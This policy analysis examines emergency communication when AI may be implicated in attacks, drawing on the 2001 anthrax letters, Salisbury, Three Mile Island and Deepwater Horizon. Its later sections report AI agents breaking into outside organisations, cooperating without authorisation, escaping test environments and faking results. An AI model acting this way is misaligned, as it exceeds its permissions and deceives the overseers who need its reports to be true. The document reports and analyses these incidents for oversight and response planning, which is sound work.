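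Early warnings also depend on the first victims reporting the attack. Once CISA's final rule takes effect, a 2022 law will require many infrastructure operators to report substantial cyberattacks to CISA within 72 hours. The rule reached the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). For now, a water utility may hear about an attack on its neighbours only if one of them chooses to report it.

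## Who speaks during a biological emergency in which AI may have played a part?

In an outbreak, the local or state health department usually speaks first, and federal agencies join in as the disease spreads or the police begin to suspect a crime. The health department takes this role because an outbreak has no equivalent of the hacked company that US cyber policy allows to speak first. The victims are patients in different hospitals, and the first person to notice a pattern may be a doctor or a technician in a county laboratory.

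### Who leads on what

The main US plan is FEMA's *Biological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023). State and local health authorities are mainly responsible for public health measures in their areas. They can act independently, so one county may close its schools while the next keeps them open. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), leads the federal health response. If someone may have released the disease deliberately, the FBI leads a criminal investigation at the same time.

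On paper, residents would hear about school closures from the county, about antibiotics from the health department and the CDC, and about a suspect from the FBI. The annex is less clear about who the main spokesperson would be. It gives that role on health to the HHS secretary, or someone the secretary picks, and calls a single federal spokesperson "essential". But on the same page it has the homeland security secretary coordinate federal announcements through a national joint information centre. It also allows HHS to hand the lead on public affairs to the CDC or another of its agencies, and says the spokesperson may come from the National Security Council, a state "or elsewhere". In a suspected attack, the White House communications director also coordinates the messages. A team that had practised together could keep these jobs separate, but a county press officer who had never met these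 people would not know whose call to return first.

FEMA lets the lead agency or the group that coordinates the federal response decide whether to open a joint information centre. AI developers have no obvious place in the plan. When the annex explains why private companies matter, it gives owners of lorries, landfills and incinerators as examples. It also deferred the health response to toxins such as ricin, which FEMA's *Biologically Derived Toxins Addendum to the Biological Incident Annex* (2025) now covers.

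### Telling the World Health Organization

The International Health Regulations are a treaty among almost all the world's countries. Article 6, which the Council of the EU reprints, requires governments to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing any event that may amount to an international public health emergency. US officials have 48 hours for the assessment, so WHO might not hear until three days after the first federal alert. Governments must also share what they know about unusual events, whatever their origin, without waiting for the police to decide whether there was a crime.

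Under FEMA's annex, however, officials responding to a bioterrorist attack should coordinate with the Attorney General before they release information to WHO. The footnote containing this instruction makes no allowance for the deadline for notifying WHO. Officials can meet both duties if the notice contains only case numbers, laboratory results and control measures, which other countries need, and leaves out anything about suspects.

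WHO normally keeps a government's notice confidential at first. The amended Regulations (WHO, 2024) allow it to share the information with other countries without the affected government's agreement in certain cases, such as when it has declared an international emergency or confirmed the facts by accepted epidemiological methods. It may then inform the public if other reports are already circulating and people need an authoritative, independent account. WHO can also act on unofficial reports. On 1 January 2020 it asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. Chinese officials replied on 3 January, and WHO published its first notice on 5 January.

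The United States rejected the latest amendments to the International Health Regulations in 2025 and left WHO in January 2026. Lawyers could dispute whether the older text still binds a country that has left, so the 24-hour rule may now be only a policy that the United States sets for itself.

### The disease comes first and the origin later

After a cyberattack, investigators often find traces of the intruder while repairing the damage, but in an outbreak they may have only sick people to examine. FEMA expects that it could take hours to identify the pathogen, days to find out where people were exposed, and months to learn how deadly it is. The first cases may appear far from the release site, and a deliberate release may look exactly like a natural outbreak.

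Protective advice cannot wait until investigators know who or what caused the emergency. In the first 24 to 48 hours after a biological release, the steps that help most are taking medicines, removing contaminated clothing, showering and staying indoors. These steps are the same whether the source was a state, a lone chemist or a laboratory leak, and whether or not AI was involved.

Federal agencies treat every suspected criminal incident involving a biological agent as deliberate until the Attorney General, acting through the FBI, decides otherwise. This working rule is sensible because it makes investigators preserve evidence from the start. But if a press officer repeated the assumption in public, it would sound like a finding.

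The question of AI will usually come up later still. On 1 January 2025 a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, and six days later the police announced that he had used ChatGPT in his planning. After a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May, federal prosecutors disclosed 18 days later that he had asked an AI chat program about explosives. In both cases the attacker was dead at the scene and investigators could search his devices, which they cannot do when they have no suspect.

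A developer could search its own logs, but it would need the health agencies to tell it which pathogen to look for, and roughly when and where. The search would also return many innocent people. If a model had 100 million users and one in 100,000 of them had asked about the pathogen in the month before the outbreak, the search would return 1,000 accounts. Once the outbreak was in the news, journalists, students and frightened parents would add many thousands more.

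### The anthrax letters of 2001

In September and October 2001 somebody posted at least four letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. The letters caused 22 cases of anthrax, five of them fatal, according to *U.S. Postal Service*, a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Nine of the patients were postal workers linked to sorting centres in Trenton, New Jersey, and at Brentwood in Washington.

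The first patient doctors diagnosed was Robert Stevens, a photo editor at a tabloid publisher in Florida. On 4 October the HHS secretary, Tommy Thompson, told reporters at the White House that it appeared to be an isolated case and mentioned that Stevens had drunk from a stream in North Carolina. Many people took the stream to be the source. But Stevens had inhalation anthrax, which people get by breathing in spores, and there had been no case in the United States since 1976. He died the next day, and investigators soon found spores in his office. Thompson could have said that nobody yet knew how Stevens had caught the disease, which would still have been true a week later.

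Too many people then spoke publicly, with too few experts among them. HHS at first routed press requests for the CDC's scientists through Washington, which made the scientists hard to reach. Reporters heard from Thompson, the surgeon general, the FBI, the postmaster general, New York's mayor, members of Congress and Tom Ridge, the new homeland security adviser. Congressional leaders called the powder sent to the Senate "weapons-grade", while other officials played this down.

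The worst mistake was underestimating the danger to postal workers. A Senate employee opened one of the letters on 15 October, and staff in the building quickly received tests and antibiotics. Health officials advised that the letter posed little danger at Brentwood, the mail facility that had sorted it, because it had stayed sealed until delivery, according to Government Executive's *Three years after anthrax, postal response system very different* (2004). On 18 October the postmaster general held a press conference inside the Brentwood building to reassure people. Three days later doctors confirmed inhalation anthrax in a Brentwood worker, and the Postal Service closed the building. Two of his colleagues died on 21 and 22 October.

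The sorting machines had squeezed the envelopes and forced out the spores. Earlier that year, a Canadian defence laboratory had shown that spores could escape from a sealed envelope, but the people advising the Postal Service did not know of the experiment. They seem to have believed their own advice, but they failed to tell the workers that it rested on an assumption nobody had checked at Brentwood.

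GAO later recommended that the Postal Service "err on the side of caution" and share information quickly, but the service was slow to stop overstating how safe its buildings were. At a contaminated sorting centre in Connecticut, managers told workers about "trace" amounts of anthrax, although one sample had contained about three million spores. In 2003, after the clean-up at Brentwood, the Postal Service told staff that the building was "100 percent free" of anthrax. According to GAO's testimony, also titled *U.S. Postal Service* (2003), the service agreed to revise such messages because nobody could guarantee that no risk remained.

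According to a summary by NCJRS, a US Justice Department research library, GAO's *Bioterrorism* (2003) reported that state and local officials credited their earlier planning for their rapid and coordinated response. They had still underestimated how many public and private bodies they would have to coordinate with.

Later studies found lasting damage to trust. For a 2005 article in the *American Journal of Public Health*, Blanchard and colleagues ran focus groups with Brentwood workers and Senate staff, and both groups complained about inconsistent information. Many Brentwood workers, most of whom were Black, also believed that officials had treated them worse than Senate staff. Quinn, Thomas and McAllister reported similar distrust among postal workers the same year. Because these studies relied on volunteers' recollections, they are more reliable on what people resented than on how many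 people resented it.

The effect of distrust on behaviour is less clear. Shepard and colleagues found in 2002 that only 44% of the people they surveyed had taken antibiotics for the full 60 days that the CDC advised. The figure was 64% at Brentwood and 21% at a New York sorting centre. Brentwood's workers may have followed the advice more often, despite their distrust, because they had seen two colleagues die. The advice itself also mattered. When HHS offered exposed people a vaccine in December without recommending it, only about 200 of roughly 10,000 took it.

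The table sets out who would normally answer each of the public's questions, and how long an answer took in earlier cases.

| Question | Main speaker | Time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the disease? | State laboratory and the CDC | Anthrax, 2001: two days after Stevens reached hospital |
| What should exposed people do? | Local health department, on the CDC's advice | Anthrax: the same day for Senate staff, six days later for Brentwood |
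| Did someone do this deliberately? | FBI | Anthrax: about a week after the diagnosis |
| Who did it? | FBI | Anthrax: almost seven years |
| Did the culprit use an AI model? | FBI, from seized devices or a developer's records | Las Vegas: six days; Palm Springs: 18 days |

In August 2008, the FBI named the army scientist Bruce Ivins as its suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks, after he had killed himself. A National Research Council panel concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. In 2002, Attorney General John Ashcroft had publicly called another scientist, Steven Hatfill, a "person of interest". The government later cleared Hatfill and settled his lawsuit for about $5.8 million. An official who blamed the wrong company's model in the first week of an incident could do similar harm.

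### Salisbury, 2018

British officials handled their first statements better after Russian agents poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former spy, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury on 4 March 2018. The poison, Novichok, is a nerve agent, so the attack was chemical and the poison could not spread like flu. But as in 2001, officials had to advise the public about an invisible danger while the police hunted for its source.

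On 7 March the chief medical officer, Sally Davies, and the head of counter-terrorism policing, Mark Rowley, appeared together. Rowley spoke about the crime and Davies about the risk, which she called "low, based on the current evidence available". Davies later wrote that the prime minister's office and the police had asked her to make the statement, according to This is The Coast, a local radio station's site that covered the public inquiry. Prime Minister Theresa May addressed blame separately, telling Parliament on 12 March that Russia was "highly likely" to be responsible.

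The separation did not hold everywhere. On 3 April the head of Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory, said his scientists had identified the poison as Novichok but had not established where it was made. The Foreign Office then deleted a tweet that had credited the laboratory with tracing it to Russia. The government's conclusion stood because it also relied on intelligence, but news coverage focused on the tweet for several days. An AI developer's logs could cause the same problem. If they showed that a suspect had asked a model about a pathogen, a minister might cite the company as having confirmed that the model helped the suspect make it.

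The health advice also had a gap, because officials had not told the public to avoid picking up things they hadn't dropped. The law firm Bevan Brittan reports that officials had assumed professional assassins would dispose of the poison properly, but the attackers had left a perfume bottle of Novichok behind. Almost four months later Charlie Rowley, who is no relation of the police officer, gave it to his partner, Dawn Sturgess, who died on 8 July. Davies told the inquiry she had a "strong recollection" of such a warning in March, but nobody could find a record of one, and a senior police officer did not remember it.

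The inquiry's chairman, Lord Hughes, found in December 2025 that leaving out the warning had been a "reasonable conclusion" at the time, according to Coast FM. Sturgess's family stressed a different but compatible finding. In a statement reported by The Independent, their side said the inquiry had found the public health response deficient, notably because officials should have circulated training for emergency responders more widely.

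Salisbury is therefore a good model for the first press conference, but not for the months that followed. In an outbreak, a doctor and a police officer could easily appear together in the same way, each answering for their own subject. Officials could also keep a written log of every piece of advice, which would have settled what Davies said in March. An infectious disease would demand more, because the advice would have to change repeatedly as the disease spread. Officials in both cities relied on assumptions about things they couldn't see. In Washington they assumed that a sealed envelope wouldn't leak, and in Salisbury that the attackers had left no poison behind. People would have been safer if officials had told them these assumptions along with the advice. A developer that gave an early assurance that its safeguards had blocked an attacker would be making the same kind of assumption.

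### Health advice and police evidence

A health department wants to publish where and when people were exposed so that those people can get treatment. The police may want to withhold the same details, since a suspect who hears them can destroy evidence or run, and details that only the culprit knows help to test a confession. Both agencies would leave out anything that could help a copycat.

FEMA's annex requires officials to consult the FBI before they issue press releases with sensitive information about a crime. They don't need the FBI's approval, so the health agency still decides what to release. However, the rule sets no deadline for the FBI to reply, and a cautious official could treat an unanswered email as a refusal.

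The annex also lists what the two sides should share with each other. Health officials should share patients' names and dates of birth, laboratory results, and the places and times of possible exposure. Police should share what they learn about the agent, how someone spread it and who else might be a target. Both sides should start sharing before they have confirmed a crime, because early exchange helps contain the outbreak and catch the culprit. They may also interview patients together, which is efficient, but a patient who bought drugs at the place of exposure may not admit it in front of a detective.

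Agencies can settle much of this in advance. The FBI and the CDC publish a handbook on joint investigations and train local officials to use it. In 2008, the CDC and the Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance issued a model agreement that a health department and a police force can adapt and sign. The most useful clause would list the facts that health officials can always release at once. They could then announce, "If you were in Central Station between 8 and 10 on Tuesday morning, call this number," while the police withheld the fact that they had found a container there.

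A suspect's conversations with an AI model would fit among the things police should share, though neither list includes them. They could show which strain the suspect wanted or whether he had asked about drug resistance, and doctors could use that to choose a medicine. The developer would first have to find the conversations, and the FBI would have to pass on the medical information without waiting for the rest of the case.

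### What AI has added to biological capability so far

An early claim that "AI made this" would meet immediate objections, since the best experiment on the question found no clear effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) describes a trial, run from June to August 2025, that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models or only the internet. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble rebuilding a virus from its genetic material. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

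A company accused of helping an attacker would cite those numbers. They are weaker evidence of safety than they look, because so few people in either group succeeded. By a standard calculation, the trial would have needed roughly 300 people in each group to detect a doubling of the success rate reliably. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, including cell culture, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance, to 2.62.

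The models have improved since, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with those of 2026. The companies' own assessments are more worrying. In Anthropic's 2025 test of Claude Opus 4, people who used the model wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about 2.5 times as high as those of people with only the internet. The test measured written planning, where chatbots are strongest, not lab work. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Developers have commercial reasons both to advertise their models' abilities and to play down the danger, so outside replication would be more informative than their claims about either.

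An outbreak might also involve a pathogen designed with a specialised biological model. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used one of these models to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of about 300 designs worked. These viruses are harmless to people, and experts did the laboratory work. A pathogen designed this way might have a strange genetic sequence, but a strange sequence could also come from natural evolution or ordinary engineering.

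"AI made this" could therefore mean that a chatbot coached a beginner, that it saved an expert a few weeks, or that a design tool wrote part of the genome. Investigators could learn fairly quickly from a seized laptop that a suspect had used a model. To show that the model made a difference, they would have to work out what he could have done without it, and the trial suggests that this is hard to measure even with 153 volunteers and a control group. The FBI is the right body to announce that a suspect used a model. No American plan yet gives anyone the job of judging whether the model made a difference, although NIST, whose staff already test advanced models, would be a natural choice. Until someone has that job, health officials who are asked about AI in the first week should refer reporters to the FBI and return to the advice on treatment.

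## Should the company whose AI is implicated be inside the centre?

If health officials refer reporters' questions about AI to the FBI, the FBI will have to ask the developer most of them. In a large incident, the agencies therefore need to decide how closely to involve the company. Under FEMA's rules, a member of a joint information centre helps to coordinate what the public hears and controls information about its own programmes. Membership would therefore give a lot of influence over public information to a company whose product may have helped to cause the emergency.

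### What the company knows and what it could lose

The case for letting the company in is mostly practical. The company holds the logs, and only it can confirm that it has closed an attacker's accounts or withdrawn a model. It can also correct mistakes quickly. Suppose a police chief is about to tell reporters that the attacker used a particular model, but the company has never released that model. A company engineer who sees the draft statement can point this out in a minute. If the company first hears the claim on television, it has to contradict the police in public, and news coverage shifts to the dispute.

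On the other hand, the developer may face lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers, and the wording of a single sentence can affect how much it pays. It would rarely need to lie to protect itself. For example, "the attacker used several AI tools" and "the attacker used one company's model for most of the work" can both be true, and that company would argue for the first. The developer's presence may do harm even if it behaves perfectly, because people who see a company's name on an official statement may suspect that its lawyers negotiated the text. They may then also doubt the safety advice, such as whether their water is safe to drink.

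Nuclear and oil companies have posed the same problem for decades, because they also own the instruments and carry the liability.

### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania lost cooling water, and part of its core melted. That morning the state's lieutenant governor, William Scranton, told reporters there was no danger to the public, relying largely on information from the plant. By late afternoon he told them that the situation was "more complex than the company first led us to believe".

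The Kemeny Commission, President Carter's inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident, found no systematic cover-up. The operator, Metropolitan Edison, had tried to minimise the accident on the first day despite substantial evidence that it was serious. But later in the week the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), became the source of exaggerated stories. Because of a scientific error, some of its staff feared that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode, and the agency was then slow to confirm that it would not. According to an editorial in The Washington Post, the NRC's chairman said two days into the accident that he and the governor were like "a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions".

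Officials tried to reduce the confusion by limiting who spoke to the press. The White House had one NRC engineer, Harold Denton, speak about the state of the plant, and Metropolitan Edison stopped holding its own press conferences on 31 March. The Kemeny Commission accepted that confusion fell after officials told several potential sources not to talk. But reporters check facts by asking several people, and they resented losing that chance. The bubble scare, the most frightening error of the week, peaked that weekend, so the company's silence did not prevent it. An industry engineer with the right to comment on drafts might have helped, since the NRC's own experts disagreed about the chemistry.

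The Commission's main complaint was that the utility, the NRC and the media had all failed to prepare well enough to serve the public. Some of the people who briefed the press lacked the technical knowledge to explain events and could not reach colleagues who had it. Those who understood the reactor spoke in jargon, and many reporters had nobody to explain it to them.

### What nuclear operators must now plan and rehearse

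In August 1980 the NRC made joint planning a condition of running a reactor. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency plans*, the NRC will not issue an initial operating licence without reasonable assurance that the operator and the authorities can and will protect people in a radiological emergency. The plans must name the main contact points for the news media, including their physical location, and ensure that "procedures for coordinated dissemination of information to the public are established". They must also set the content of the first and follow-up messages.

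Under the rule, state and local authorities must plan to rely on the operator's information, such as plant readings, when they decide on the minimum first steps to protect people outside the plant, including whether residents should leave. Under joint NRC and FEMA guidance from 1980, each main organisation should name a spokesperson with access to all necessary information and arrange for the spokespeople to exchange information promptly. The operator therefore works alongside the authorities but speaks for itself. According to *Communicating During and After a NPP Incident*, a guide for official communicators, updates after an accident will often come from a joint information centre near the plant. The NRC lists a separate manual on how to plan one.

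Nuclear plant operators must exercise their plans every two years, according to the NRC (2005). Each exercise must test the public notification system and the timing and content of the procedures, and operators must correct any deficiencies it reveals. Exercises were annual until the NRC (1996) changed the rule, after Virginia Electric Power Company petitioned for the longer interval in 1992.

It is hard to know how well these arrangements would work, because no American plant has declared a general emergency, the highest of four levels, since Three Mile Island. Exercises can test whether press officers know which building to go to and whether the draft messages make sense, but they cannot easily test whether a company would admit severe damage on the first day. State and federal teams can at least check the operator's account by measuring radiation themselves, but they would have no similar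 way to check an AI developer's logs.

Anyone who copied these rules for AI would need to drop the exemption that lets a reactor load fuel and run at up to 5% of its power before federal officials have reviewed the plans for the surrounding area. That is reasonable for a reactor, but AI can cause harm before it is deployed, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did when they broke into outside organisations during training and tests. The provision for states or counties that refuse to take part in planning would transfer well. The operator can still get a licence if it made a sustained effort to involve them and has a plan that makes up for their absence. A developer could meet its duty in the same way when a small county has no time to take part.

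The nuclear rules may also loosen. In July the NRC (2026) proposed to let all reactor types use performance-based emergency planning and to let planning zones vary with each plant's design. Under the existing rule, a plant whose zone ends at its own fence is already exempt from the standards for offsite plans, so smaller zones could mean that fewer counties rehearse with their local operator. The proposal was not yet final in October, when the NRC completed a narrower rule on test data. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes that rule as the first major change to the NRC's reactor rules under the same presidential order.

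### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 workers, and BP's well leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico until 15 July. Under US law the company responsible for a spill pays for the response and helps carry it out, so BP joined the Coast Guard in a unified command and its press staff joined the joint information centre. The Coast Guard had designed its model for such centres after the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989, and that model includes the company's press officers.

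The centres worked well for a few days, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Incident Specific Preparedness Review (ISPR)* (2011). On 29 April the government declared a spill of national significance, and the White House and the Department of Homeland Security took control of the messages. Local centres could no longer release information or pictures without the department's approval, and many senior staff at the command posts did not know what they could tell reporters. The change also shut BP out of many media appearances. The review concluded that isolating the company produced a "dysfunctional" centre, in which officials no longer wrote messages jointly.

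Meanwhile, the public was asking who was in charge. On 1 June Admiral Thad Allen, the national incident commander, began daily briefings without BP, and these replaced the joint ones. Oil & Gas Journal's *Communicating with the public* describes this as a symbolic breakup, because the unified command stayed intact. The Coast Guard's reviewers thought Allen became a credible spokesman. They also complained that news reports had portrayed the Coast Guard and BP sometimes as at odds and sometimes as colluding. They found "absolutely no evidence" of collusion.

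The reviewers were judging a model that the Coast Guard had designed, and their task excluded finding fault, so their preference for keeping BP in the centre should be treated with some caution. The dispute over the size of the leak is a better test of that arrangement.

| Date in 2010 | Barrels a day | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | 1,000 | Coast Guard and BP |
| 28 April | 5,000 | Coast Guard, using a government scientist's estimate |
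| Mid-May | About 70,000 | Steven Wereley, an engineer at Purdue University |
| 27 May | 12,000 to 19,000 | Government technical group |
| 15 June | 35,000 to 60,000 | Government scientists |
| 2 August | 62,000 at the start, 53,000 by mid-July | Government scientists |

BP had a strong reason to prefer low estimates of the leak, because the federal fine could reach $4,300 per barrel. At 5,000 barrels a day for 87 days, the maximum fine would have been about $1.9 billion. At the government's later total of 4.9 million barrels, it would have been about $21 billion. In 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to obstructing Congress over information about the flow. It also paid $525 million to settle a regulator's charge that it had given investors the 5,000-barrel estimate when its own data indicated a much higher rate. This is compatible with the Coast Guard's finding, since a company can mislead officials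 who work beside it in good faith.

The government was also at fault. The figure of 5,000 came from one of its own scientists. President Obama had appointed a National Commission to investigate the spill, and its staff alleged that his administration had suppressed government scientists' efforts to publicise the leak's true size, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary, *Study Slams Confusion, Waste in BP Oil Spill Response*. The staff judged that the low estimates had made the government look either incompetent or less than candid. A second staff paper found that the public was confused about who was in charge, partly because Allen saw his centre's main job as handling senior politicians and the media.

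Outsiders corrected the flow estimate once they had evidence. BP released a short video of the leak on 12 May, and within days Wereley had used it to calculate a flow about 13% above the starting rate the government eventually settled on. A federal judge later put the total lower, at 4.0 million barrels, or about 46,000 a day on average, which is still nine times the estimate officials had repeated for a month. The government raised its figure on 27 May, while BP was still appearing at the joint briefings, so removing the company from them in June cannot explain the improvement.

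### Three ways to involve a developer

In both industries, the company's presence mattered less than whether it could block a sentence and whether anyone could check its facts. The agencies could choose among three designs, which differ mainly in how much power the company has over drafts.

| Design | What the company may do | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full member | Help write statements and approve those that concern it | Officials get its facts quickly | It delays or softens bad news |
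| Technical liaison | Answer questions and check relevant drafts for errors within a time limit | Officials control the wording | It shares less because it cannot control the use |
| Separate speaker | Publish its own statements after sending the centre a copy | The public can see who is claiming what | The accounts conflict, and the centre learns less |

Suppose attackers have changed the settings of water pumps in several towns, and the centre drafts this sentence: "The attackers used the company's model to write their code, and its safeguards did not stop them."

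A full member could hold up the second half of the sentence until it had finished investigating, which might take weeks. Full membership has some support from the U.S. Coast Guard's report that its shared centres have worked in hundreds of responses over 20 years. But most of those were ordinary spills, where officials could see the slick and the company had little to gain from arguing. The reviewers acknowledged that the model cannot absorb outside political pressure in a very large incident, and a large AI-enabled attack would bring the same pressure.

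A technical liaison would have perhaps 20 minutes to comment on the sentence. She might report that the safeguards had refused about half of the attackers' requests. The centre could add this and attribute it to the company, or release the sentence unchanged and keep a note of her objection. If she didn't reply, the sentence would go out on time. The danger is that the company's lawyers tell her to say as little as possible. Officials can reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand on a few facts she will always supply, such as whether the company has closed the attackers' accounts and whether its logs show other targets.

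As a separate speaker, the company would publish its own account the same afternoon, after sending the centre a copy. An attack by the company's own agent calls for this design. A company that speaks early and alone can give false reassurance, as Metropolitan Edison did on the first day at Three Mile Island. But Lieutenant Governor Scranton was able to contradict the company within hours, which would have been harder if they had signed the morning's statement together.

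The best default combines the second and third designs. The company has a liaison in the centre who cannot veto statements, and it remains free to speak for itself about its own service and mistakes. Nuclear operators work in roughly this way, and aviation investigators also use a manufacturer's engineers while limiting what the manufacturer may say in public. The arrangement also works better when an attack involves several developers, because each liaison would read only the sentences about her own company's model, whereas full members might expect to comment on statements about a competitor. A company can co-sign a single warning to utilities without gaining a right to approve anything else.

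The centre's first release should explain the company's role. It could say, "The company is giving us technical information. It does not approve our statements." Drawing this line later can look like a falling-out, as it did when officials separated their briefings from BP's six weeks into the disaster. Officials could also have taken BP off the podium but kept its staff in the room to answer questions, which would have met much of the Coast Guard's complaint about losing the company's help.

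### Who can check the company's account

Wereley could work from a video because oil leaves a visible plume. Checking a developer's account requires its transcripts, which some outsiders got to read after the Hugging Face attack in July. OpenAI engaged CrowdStrike to validate its key findings and invited researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory.

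For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, read or searched about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and questioned nine of the company's researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.

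OpenAI set the dates the review would cover. The agreed scope excluded the company's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and OpenAI's own investigation, so the review could not settle why the company had taken a week to notice the attack. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text. The researchers' private report contained over 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning, and the company allowed 30 in the public version. The researchers write that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

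The researchers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models on the data. The credits seem a small concern, since they paid for the analysis. More importantly, the researchers admit that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. They also had so much material that they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the unauthorised cooperation between agents. They found no instance of the model lying to them but could not rule it out.

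Their first visit began on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI named itself as the source of the attack, and their report came out on 26 August, 36 days after that announcement. That is fast for research but too slow for a joint information centre. They could have made a short statement after the first visit, but they would have had to make clear that they had seen only about 285 transcripts, selected by OpenAI. On the third visit OpenAI gave them 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board, and they revised their report significantly.

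METR has since asked for stronger terms, under which independent researchers would lead or review investigations of the worst incidents and be able to run the models and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. With so many cases, a small non-profit could visit only a few companies and would probably have to turn down others during the week of a major attack.

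State institutes are the obvious alternative. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, already test some models before release by agreement with the developers. The public pays their staff, and the police could show them evidence they would not share with a non-profit. Someone from an institute could sit in the centre and explain the transcripts in plain language, a job nobody did well in 1979.

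An institute that tested a model before release and raised no alarm also has its own record to defend. Its scientists are also government employees, and according to the National Commission's staff, that was the problem with the oil estimates in 2010. An institute would therefore need a written right to publish its findings without approval from the officials who run the centre. A non-profit doesn't answer to a minister but depends on the companies' goodwill. Using both an institute and a non-profit would give reporters two sources with different weaknesses, which is close to what the Kemeny Commission thought reporters had lost at Three Mile Island.

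Either kind of evaluator would need signed access terms before an emergency, because lawyers would otherwise spend the first week negotiating them. The evaluator's first statement could be short: "We have read 285 transcripts, which the company chose. They show that its agents carried out the attack. We have not checked whether the company could have stopped it sooner."

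## What should the public be told about the AI's role, and how soon?

When a town's water supply fails, residents first want to know what to do, then what has happened, and perhaps later what part an AI played. Within minutes, a centre can tell people to boil their water, and within hours it can describe the damage, but it may need weeks to establish from transcripts what a model contributed. If one statement had to cover everything, the safety advice would have to wait for those findings.

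### Why the advice can go out first

The right advice depends on the hazard. If attackers have lowered the pressure in the pipes, germs can get in and residents should boil their water. If they have changed the dose of a treatment chemical, boiling may not help and residents need bottled water. Engineers therefore have to find out roughly what the attackers changed before the centre can give the right instruction, but as in an outbreak, they don't need to know whether AI was involved.

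There are exceptions. If an AI agent inside a widely used product is still causing harm, people need to know which product to switch off. If criminals are phoning residents with a cloned copy of the mayor's voice, people need to know how to recognise a genuine call. But the centre needs only one fact in each case and can leave open how the attack began.

Research on warnings gives no reason to include the AI's role either. In a 1990 review of research on emergency warnings, Mileti and Sorensen recommended that a warning cover the hazard, its place and time, the protective action to take and the source of the message. *This needs to be told to everyone*, an experiment on warnings about alcohol and breast cancer, used a signal word, the risk, its effect and steps to avoid it. Neither list includes who is to blame.

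Officials sometimes have to choose between speed and detail. Zhang, Liu and Peng (2026), in *Timely or detailed?*, analysed data from 293 Chinese cities and ran an experiment with 158 people. They recommend quick, general announcements if a government wants people to follow and share the news, and detailed announcements, even if they come later, if it wants people to take precautions. Following this literally would be dangerous in a chemical leak, where a delay would do more harm than a day's delay in mask advice during the pandemic they studied. Their finding better supports writing the detail beforehand, so that staff only have to fill in the street names.

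Governments and developers also should not wait to establish the AI's role before telling the public what happened. *Early COVID-19 Government Communication Is Associated With Reduced Interest in the QAnon Conspiracy Theory* found less interest in QAnon in places where governments spoke early about the virus. This correlation may not be causal, since governments that speak early may differ in other ways. *V-CHIMERA* (2026), a paper on cyber crises, argues that rumours affect whether people install security updates and report suspicious activity. If so, silence about the damage could also make the attack harder to stop.

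### A scale of claims

Reporters will ask, "Did AI do this?" That question contains several claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone used an AI model | Chats on a seized device, or code and traffic left on the victim's network | Police, the victim, security firms |
| It was this company's model | Account records that match the time and content of the attack | The developer, sometimes police or outside researchers |
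| It did a stated share of the work | The developer's logs compared with the victim's | Developer and victim together |
| It made a material difference | Tests of what the attacker could have done without it | Independent evaluators |
| It acted without instruction | The full transcript, including the operator's instructions and everything the agent read | The developer, with an outside check |

Chats on a suspect's laptop are good evidence that someone used an AI model. The style of a piece of code is much weaker evidence, because people copy AI-written code from websites and attackers can imitate its style. The centre should say which kind of evidence it has.

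Identifying the model can take longer than establishing that an AI was involved. Hugging Face was able to tell the public that an AI agent had attacked it, but no one could name the model until five days later. Companies need to be just as careful when they deny involvement. "We have found no account linked to the attack" is much weaker than "our model was not used", because the attacker may have reached the model through another company's product, or the company may have deleted the logs. A company that denies involvement should also say what it searched for and which dates the search covered.

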